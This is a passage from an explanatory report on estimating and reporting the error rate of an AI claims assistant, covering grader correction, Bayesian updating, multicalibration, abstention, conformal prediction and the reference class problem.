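The claim applies to one configuration, one group of users and one period. It stops applying if the model version, prompt or grader changes. A change to the grader matters because the correction uses that grader's sensitivity and specificity. Revised policy terms can also make the gold labels out of date.

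Some of these changes happen without anyone in the office deciding on them. In the experiment that sorted parliamentary questions by topic, Yorke requested the model by the provider's general name for it instead of a dated version. The main runs took place in April 2026 and the repeats in September, so Yorke could not separate the effect of different prompts from changes over those five months. Someone had also deleted the cloud environment that stored the raw April outputs. An office can avoid both problems by requesting a dated version where the provider offers one and keeping every answer.

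A small change to the system may not require a new audit. The office can run the old and new versions on the same random sample of logged questions and count how often their rulings differ. Where the rulings agree, both are right or both are wrong, so the error rate cannot have changed by more than the share of questions on which they differ. This bound requires no new labels. If 3% of the rulings differ, the 26.7% error rate becomes a range of 23.7% to 29.7%, which the adjusters can narrow by marking only the answers that changed.

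The office also needs to know how often the old version's rulings change when it is rerun on the same questions. Yorke ran an unchanged configuration five times over 1,200 questions, and on average two runs gave different labels to 2.78% of them. By that standard, if a new version changes 3% of rulings, most of the difference may be run-to-run variation. But even a large difference does not mean that the error rate has changed much, because corrected errors can offset new ones, as they largely did among Yorke's eight configurations.

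A change of users is easier to watch for, because the log records what people ask. The tipping points already calculated can serve as alarm thresholds. If difficult questions pass 58% of the total, the assistant is probably over the limit even if nothing else has changed. If farm questions grow to a fifth of the total, the bounds widen to 21% and 41%.

The office cannot detect a conditional shift from the log, so it also needs some newly marked answers even when everything appears stable. A random sample of 50 a month would have a margin of error of about 12 points, so any single month's sample could miss a slow decline. Pooled over a year, these samples would make a respectable audit, provided the assistant had stayed the same.

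### What the report should state

The nearest thing to an official American standard, NIST AI 800-2, is still a draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. In mid-November, NIST's list of AI news had no notice of a final version. The guide's practices are voluntary and cover automated benchmark tests of language models and agents, which is narrower than an audit of an assistant in daily use.

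The draft's last part covers analysing and reporting results. According to Princeton University's comment, it calls for evaluators to quantify uncertainty, share details and data, and qualify their claims. The draft suggests considering results for individual questions as well as totals, and treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. It also warns that a statistical analysis may omit factors such as prompt format, which can shift a score randomly or systematically. The Princeton researchers also want reports to include worst cases and the spread of severity. They add that a system with 90% accuracy may be good enough to help a person who checks its work but inadequate when it acts alone.

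*Best Practice* (2026), a July guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft and gives the grader more attention. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union. The guide tells evaluators to validate automatic scoring against human judgments on a representative sample and to check the grader for bias. They should also record each change they make to the test along the way, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The guide does not cover how to interpret results, so evaluators who follow it still have to decide what conclusions the validated scores support.

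NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) starts from the organisation's goals. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST announced the draft on 7 August and took comments until 6 October. It sets out four stages for building a tailored assessment. In the assessment, "Events" and "Tools" test the system and produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. This suits the claims office better than a benchmark guide because the office cares about what happens to real claims.

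Rules for public bodies leave larger gaps. Yorke examined 37 British and EU policy documents and found that both sets call for testing and human oversight, but do not consistently call for reports on answers that change between runs, errors that several configurations share, or the selective removal of cases. The EU documents require substantial testing from providers but leave them important choices about measures and acceptable thresholds. A report could satisfy many of these documents and still give the 10% without mentioning the grader or the mix of questions.

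For the claims office, a defensible statement might read:

> In June, the assistant (model version, prompt and settings attached) gave wrong rulings on an estimated 27% of routine and difficult questions, with a 95% interval of 19% to 35%. We have not audited farm questions, which make up a tenth of the total. Whatever the error rate on those, the overall rate is between 17% and 41%. We assume that the automated grader makes the same mistakes on routine and difficult questions. The evidence does not show that the error rate is below 30%. This statement no longer applies if the model, the prompt, the grader or the policy terms change, or if difficult questions exceed 58% of the total.

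With its claim, the office should report how many answers of each kind it audited, how many the grader marked wrong, how the adjusters chose and marked the gold sample, and which cases they left out and why. A reader who thinks the grader is more lenient on difficult questions can then put in a different specificity and quickly recalculate the error rate.

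## Judging a single output

An adjuster deciding whether to act on a ruling can use the assistant's error rate as a starting estimate of the chance that the ruling is wrong. The adjuster should then raise or lower that estimate based on anything they learn about this particular ruling.

### From the error rate to one ruling

Suppose the office puts every ruling through an automatic checker that flags 80% of wrong rulings and 5% of right ones. If the error rate is 10%, as in the original audit, 100 of every 1,000 rulings are wrong. The checker passes 20 of those and 855 of the 900 right ones, so a passed ruling has a 20/875, or 2.3%, chance of being wrong. If the error rate is 26.7%, as it is after correcting for the grader and the mix of questions, the checker passes about 53 wrong rulings and 696 right ones, and a passed ruling has a 7.1% chance of being wrong. The checker is equally accurate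 in both cases, but an adjuster who relied on the uncorrected audit would think a passed ruling was about a third as likely to be wrong as it is.

Bayes' theorem gives the same result in terms of odds:

odds of error after the check = odds before × (chance of this result if wrong / chance if right)

A pass multiplies the odds of error by 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, and a flag multiplies them by 0.80/0.05, or 16.

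| Starting error rate | Chance of error after a pass | Chance of error after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (original audit) | 2.3% | 64% |
| 26.7% (corrected) | 7.1% | 85% |
| 5.2% (routine questions) | 1.1% | 47% |
| 48.3% (difficult questions) | 16% | 94% |

The 95% interval for the corrected error rate was 19% to 35%, so the 7.1% could be from about 5% to 10%. The checker's figures also come from validation data. If it catches 60% of wrong rulings instead of 80%, a ruling that passes has a 13% chance of being wrong.

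A second checker with the same error rates would lower the 7.1% to 1.6%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first one's.

If the assistant states its confidence, the adjuster should start from the error rate measured at that confidence level instead of the overall error rate. Combining the two would count the same evidence twice, because the rate at that level already takes the overall rate into account. In the earlier example, answers at 60% confidence were right 69% of the time once the auditor had corrected for the grader's errors, so the adjuster should start from a 31% chance of error. If the answer then passes the checker, that chance falls to 8.6%. This calculation assumes that the checker is equally good at every level of confidence.

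### Which error rate to start from

Every ruling belongs to many groups, and the assistant's error rate differs between them. Suppose the senior adjusters mark 1,000 answers from daily use, half to routine questions and half to difficult ones, and find 267 wrong. Of the 500 difficult answers, 241 (48%) are wrong. Of the 200 answers about home insurance, 20 (10%) are wrong. A new ruling on a difficult home-insurance question belongs to both groups. If it passes the checker, its chance of being wrong is 16% starting from the 48% rate, but 2.3% starting from the 10% rate.

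Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) illustrates it with the probability that a woman called Alice will die within 12 months. A forecaster can report the death rate in a group that includes Alice, but she belongs to many such groups. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that the problem arises both for people who define probability as a frequency and for versions of the main rival theories, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief. He thinks the theories that seem to escape it don't make clear why probability should guide decisions. So the office cannot avoid the problem by calling its 16% a degree of belief.

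A natural response is to use the error rate in the overlap of the two groups, but that rate can't be calculated from the two groups' error rates. If 40 of the home-insurance questions are difficult, between 0 and 20 of those answers could be wrong, so the adjusters have to count the errors. If they find 10 wrong, or 25%, the ruling that passed the checker has a 6.6% chance of being wrong.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest group with reliable statistics, but narrower groups soon contain too few cases. For 10 errors in 40 answers, the 95% Wilson interval is 14% to 40%. If only eight of those questions concerned flooding and five of the answers were wrong, the interval would be 31% to 86%. An auditor can combine the small group's result with that of a larger one. If the 48% error rate for all difficult questions were given the weight of 20 extra answers, the estimated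 error rate for flooding would be about 52%. The right weight depends on how much such small groups usually differ from one another, which the auditor can estimate from the other groups.

A University of Kent blog post describes the legal scholar E. K. Cheng's proposal to choose between reference classes with Akaike's information criterion, a formula that rewards a statistical model for fitting the data and penalises complexity. Using the criterion makes the choice consistent and stops a lawyer from picking whichever class suits the client, but it does not show that the chosen class includes everything relevant about the case.

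### Multicalibration

*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) distinguishes reasoning from groups to individuals, as in Alice's case, from reasoning from individuals to groups. In the second approach, a model gives every individual a probability, and an auditor tests these by averaging them over groups and comparing each average with the observed frequency. If the assistant's average confidence on home-insurance questions is 95% and it is right on 90% of them, some of its individual confidences must be wrong.

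Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, makes this test a requirement. The auditor lists the groups that matter, which may overlap. Within each group, the answers at each level of confidence must be right about as often as that confidence implies.

Suppose the list contains routine, difficult and home-insurance questions, and the auditor accepts differences of up to three percentage points. The assistant starts by giving every answer 90% confidence. The auditor changes this to 94.8% for routine questions and 51.8% for difficult ones, to match each group's accuracy in the 1,000 marked answers. The home-insurance answers at 51.8% are right 75% of the time, so the auditor raises those to 75%. The remaining difficult answers are right 49.8% of the time, and the home-insurance answers at 94.8% are right 93.8% of the time. Both differences are within the limit,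 so the process stops. Each correction lowers the Brier score by the share of answers affected times the square of the change. The score cannot fall below zero, so the process always stops eventually.

The adjuster can now start from one figure for a difficult home-insurance ruling, a 25% chance of error, which is consistent with the results for every group on the list. This is a practical answer to the reference class problem, but only for those groups. Flooding was not on the list, so the figure may be far off for a flood claim. The method also needs enough marked answers for each combination of group and confidence level.

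An auditor has to choose a list of groups, because no one could achieve or even verify calibration for every possible group with finite data. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* makes this point, and argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem when a system makes many predictions, though they cannot solve it for one individual. For example, two multicalibrated models might give the same ruling a 60% and a 90% chance of being right. The auditor cannot tell from one ruling which model is better. But if the models disagree in this way about hundreds of rulings, the auditor can treat those rulings as a new group and mark a sample of them to test both models, at least one of which will be wrong about the group on average.

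### When to withhold an answer

The office may not need an exact probability for each ruling if it can send the doubtful ones to a senior adjuster. This is called abstention. With the corrected accuracies from the earlier calibration example and the audit's mix of questions, the office would have these options for 1,000 answers:

| Rule | Answers given to staff | Wrong answers among them | Error rate |
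|---|---|---|---|
| Give every answer | 1,000 | 138 | 13.8% |
| Withhold answers at 60% confidence | 800 | 76 | 9.5% |
| Give only answers at 99% confidence | 500 | 34 | 6.9% |

The threshold for review depends on what a review and a wrong ruling cost. If a review costs £20, a wrong ruling costs £200, and the review always finds the error, the office should review any ruling with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. It should therefore withhold the answers at 90% confidence for review too, because 13.8% of them are wrong.

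In *U-Trustworthy Models*, Vashistha and Farahi (2024) argue that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for decisions of this kind. They prove that a model that ranks cases correctly can support the best possible decisions even if its probabilities are wrong. In a simulation with 400 datasets of 15,000 cases, a miscalibrated model with the right ranking did as well as the ideal one, while a calibrated model with a poor ranking consistently did worse. But the result assumes that the user finds the best cut-off for each model, and the office would need labelled answers to do that, much as it would to repair the calibration. If it relied on the assistant's stated confidence to keep errors within a 5% limit, it would accept every answer given at 99% confidence, although 6.9% of those are wrong.

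Confidence may also be a poor guide to unfamiliar questions. In *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions*, Shahbazi and Asudeh (2022) instead examine the labelled cases most similar to the new one. They raise a warning if even the nearest cases are far away, because the data may not represent the new case, or if the nearest cases have conflicting outcomes. In their experiments, models consistently did worse on cases with stronger warnings, and the paper advises against relying on such predictions for critical decisions. This method would suit the farm questions, which have no close match in the audit even when the assistant is confident. The office would need a sensible way to measure how similar two questions are, and a ruling with no warning could still be wrong.

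If adjusters check only withheld answers, verification bias will distort the next audit, so they should also check a random sample of the answers the office accepts.

### Conformal prediction

Instead of withholding an uncertain answer, a system can return a set of possible answers that is likely to include the right one. Conformal prediction chooses the size of the set from calibration data. Suppose staff ask which policy clause governs a claim, and the assistant could name any of dozens. One version of the method works as follows:

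1. Collect n questions with known answers, drawn in the same way as future questions. Ask the assistant each question ten times and rank its answers by how often it gives them.
2. Give each question a score equal to the rank of the right answer. If the right answer never appears, the score is infinite.
3. Choose α, the acceptable share of misses, and calculate k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, and let M be the one in position k.
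4. For a new question, ask the assistant ten times and return its M most frequent answers.

Suppose the office uses 99 questions. The right clause ranks first on 84, second on 9 and third on 2, and never appears on the other 4. For a 90% target, k is 90 and the 90th-lowest score is 2, so the assistant returns its two most frequent answers. The new question's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among the scores, so the chance that it is no higher than the 90th is at least 90%.

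This argument holds even if the assistant is neither accurate nor calibrated, though a worse assistant would need larger sets. For a 96% target, the score in position 96 is infinite, so no list of the assistant's own answers, however long, would support the guarantee.

### Why the guarantee is only an average

The 90% is an average over questions like the calibration questions. For example, the sets might contain the right clause for 96% of routine questions but only 66% of difficult ones. If there are four routine questions for every difficult one, the average is 90%.

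*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses the method to predict a range for how much each patient's blood pressure will fall. The ranges are right 95% of the time overall, but they could be wrong for every patient under 25 if they are right often enough for older patients.

Patients would prefer a 95% guarantee for someone with exactly their own characteristics. If those characteristics vary continuously, the calibration data almost certainly contain nobody exactly like them. Unless we assume that similar patients respond similarly, the outcome for this patient could be anything. Any method that guaranteed 95% for each patient, whatever the true pattern, would therefore have to give ranges of infinite average length.

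Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker guarantee of 95% for every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. A doctor can get this by aiming for 99.5% overall, because even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would be at most 5% of it. The ranges would be very wide, but the researchers prove that no method can do substantially better for all such groups at once. The ranges can be narrower if the doctor limits the guarantee to certain groups, such as patients within some distance of one another, but they have to widen as the collection of groups gets more complex. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes later attempts to get closer to individual guarantees, including one that adds an assumption about how the scores are distributed.

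The claims office can run the method separately on routine and difficult questions. Each group needs at least nine calibration cases for a 90% target and at least 99 for a 99% target, because with fewer cases k would exceed the number of cases. As with multicalibration, the office has to name the groups in advance.

### A certificate for black-box systems

*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) uses the ranking method above to certify systems whose internal probabilities are hidden. A person marks the system's most frequent answer to each of 50 to 100 questions right or wrong. The system's "reliability level" is the number marked right divided by n + 1, which would be 84/100 in the example above. The February preprint presents this as a single number for deciding whether to deploy a system.

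In the experiments, GPT-4.1 answered each question ten times. The last column gives the share of test questions whose set included a right answer, against a target of 90%.

| Test | Reliability level | Share of sets with a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.6% | 95.6% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 83.4% | 83.8% |
| BIG-Bench (film recommendations) | 75.4% | 79.2% |
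| HumanEval (programming) | 69.9% | 70.7% |

The sets missed the target on three of the five tests. Mouzouni attributes this to questions the model could not solve, because a set of the model's answers can only include the right answer if the model gives it. That explains the misses, but the guarantee also did not apply. On MMLU, for example, the right answer never appeared for 15.2% of the test questions. When more than 10% of the calibration scores are infinite, the 90% threshold should be infinite too, but the experiment's sets contained at most two answers. The MMLU result is also uncertain because two other tables in the paper report the share as about 98%.

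Mouzouni reports that the sets included a right answer for at least 93% of the questions each model could solve. An adjuster could not use that figure, because nobody knows in advance which questions a model can solve.

The reliability level is also less certain than the word "certification" suggests. Suppose an assistant's most frequent answer is right 90% of the time, and the office marks 50 answers. Over many such audits, the reliability level would average 88%, slightly below the true rate. But in about 43% of them, at least 46 answers would be right and the level would exceed 90%. Mouzouni describes the level as a lower bound on performance, but it is one only on average. An ordinary confidence interval would show the office how far off one audit could be. When judging an individual ruling, the office can use the level only as another starting rate.

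### Wrong labels and a different case mix

Conformal prediction needs correct labels. *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (2024) acknowledges that if the labels are wrong, the guarantee applies only to the wrong labels. In practice, random mistakes usually make the sets too large. A wrong label tends to be an answer to which the system gave a low probability, so it gets a high score and raises the threshold.

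Einbinder, Bates and colleagues tested this in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (2022), using photographs that about 50 people had labelled. For calibration, they used one person's labels, which differed from the majority label on about 5% of the images. With a 90% target, the sets included the majority label about 93% of the time. In a simulation, however, the share fell below 90% when they mislabelled items from rare classes as the most common class. They conclude that users usually don't need to correct for wrong labels, but prove that no general guarantee is possible without a correction.

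The claims office has more reason to worry, because its grader tends to err in the assistant's favour. Suppose the grader accepts six of the 15 wrong top answers in the clause example. The right clause then seems to rank first on 90 of the 99 questions, so M falls from 2 to 1. The office would return one answer per question and claim that 90% are right, when only about 84% would be.

If the office knew that at most 5% of its labels were wrong, it could aim for 95% coverage. The sets would then include the label it would have recorded at least 95% of the time, and so the true answer at least 90% of the time. If it knew more about the mistakes, it could correct for them more precisely. *Privacy-Preserving Conformal Prediction Under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) describes a correction that uses known error rates to work out how the true scores are distributed, then finds the threshold from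 that distribution. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) shows that this requires no correct labels if the rates are known. But it assumes that the mistakes depend only on the true label, not on other features of the case. A grader that is more lenient on difficult questions would break that assumption.

A change in the mix of questions is a simpler problem. If the sets work for 96% of routine questions and 66% of difficult ones, the average falls from 90% to 81% when the two become equally common. The office can correct this by reweighting the calibration scores, under the same assumptions it made when reweighting the audit.

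### Does a reliable process justify its output?

Even a well-estimated error rate leaves open the philosophical question of why a system's past performance should justify believing its latest answer. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. The philosopher Juan Durán and others have extended this view to computers, calling it computational reliabilism.

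*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) examines the reliability of predictions that people make with the help of AI, such as a doctor's diagnosis that a patient must decide whether to accept. The paper argues that a record of the doctor and the AI together outperforming either alone is evidence that the process is reliable, as are continued accuracy after updates and compliance with the standards of the field. On this view, reliability is a matter of degree, and it belongs to the process rather than to any single use of it. The paper accepts that a doctor cannot determine from a performance record, at the time, whether to rely on the AI for a particular patient.

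The best-known objection comes from the philosophers Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, who argued in 1998 that any belief results from many processes, each with its own reliability. An adjuster who accepts the difficult home-insurance ruling is relying on the assistant, which is right 73% of the time. The adjuster is also relying on its answers to difficult questions (52%), its answers to difficult home-insurance questions (75%), and its answers to difficult home-insurance questions that pass the checker (93%). Unless reliabilists can say which process counts, their theory does not settle whether the belief is justified. If they define the process so narrowly that it includes only this ruling, its reliability is 100% if the ruling is right and 0% if it is wrong.

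This is the reference class problem again. Ferrario and colleagues avoid some of the ambiguity by specifying the task, the AI and the way people use it, but any task still contains many groups of cases. A reliabilist could reply, as Hájek does about probability, that rival theories face the same difficulty whenever they rely on past performance. That reply seems fair, but the adjuster still does not know which figure to use.

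The 93% is the best of these figures for the office's purposes because it is based on the most evidence about the ruling, but new evidence can still change it. If the adjuster notices that the ruling cites a clause the insurer deleted last year, the assistant's record is no longer a good reason to believe the ruling.

### Validity as applied

Courts face a similar problem with forensic evidence, since a fingerprint examiner may apply a sound method badly in a particular case. PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by scientific advisers to President Obama, therefore separates two requirements. A method has foundational validity if studies have shown it to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate. It has validity as applied if the examiner can use it reliably and did so in the case at hand. An evidence course, H2O's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, links validity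 as applied to Rule 702(d) of the US rules of evidence, which covers how an expert applied a method to the facts of the case.

An audit of the claims assistant addresses only foundational validity. To show validity as applied, the office would check the log for the ruling in question to confirm that the audited version produced it, that the assistant had the complete and current policy, and that the audit covered this kind of question. If a scanning error cut off the policy's last ten pages, the 26.7% error rate does not apply, because the audited answers came from complete policies. If the ruling passes these checks, the audit's error rate is a reasonable place to start in judging it, though the ruling may still be wrong.

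### Why good outputs do not validate the system

People also reason in the other direction, from approved outputs to the reliability of the system that produced them. Suppose the supplier shows the office 1,000 rulings that all passed the checker. If the assistant's error rate is 26.7%, about 71 of these approved rulings are wrong. The office can also learn little about the error rate from the number of passes, because the supplier can keep producing rulings until 1,000 pass.

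The share of rulings that pass is more informative. The checker would flag 12.5% of all rulings if the error rate were 10%, and 25% if it were 26.7%. The office could therefore estimate the error rate with the Rogan–Gladen correction if it knew how many rulings the supplier had tried, but it cannot do so if the supplier shows only those that passed.

If a system is poor enough, most of its accepted outputs can be wrong. Suppose an AI research system is wrong in 90% of its papers, and reviewers, like the checker, flag 80% of wrong papers and 5% of right ones. Of 1,000 papers, 275 would be accepted, and 180 of those (65%) would be wrong. A reader who saw only the accepted papers might think the system impressive.

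*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined how much evidence the developers of such systems publish. Of 24 systems, 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce a result. The paper warns that a claim may rest on a result chosen afterwards from many attempts, and that the verdict of an automated reviewer or a workshop does not verify the claim. It also cites the developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry assistant, who found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when evaluating its own work.

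An approved output is sometimes beyond reasonable doubt, for instance when a proof-checking program has accepted every step of a proof and mathematicians agree that it addresses the intended question. Confidence in the proof is then justified even if the system that wrote it is unreliable. If the system produced 99 failed proofs for every successful one, the successful one would still be sound, but it would be no reason to trust the system's next unchecked answer.
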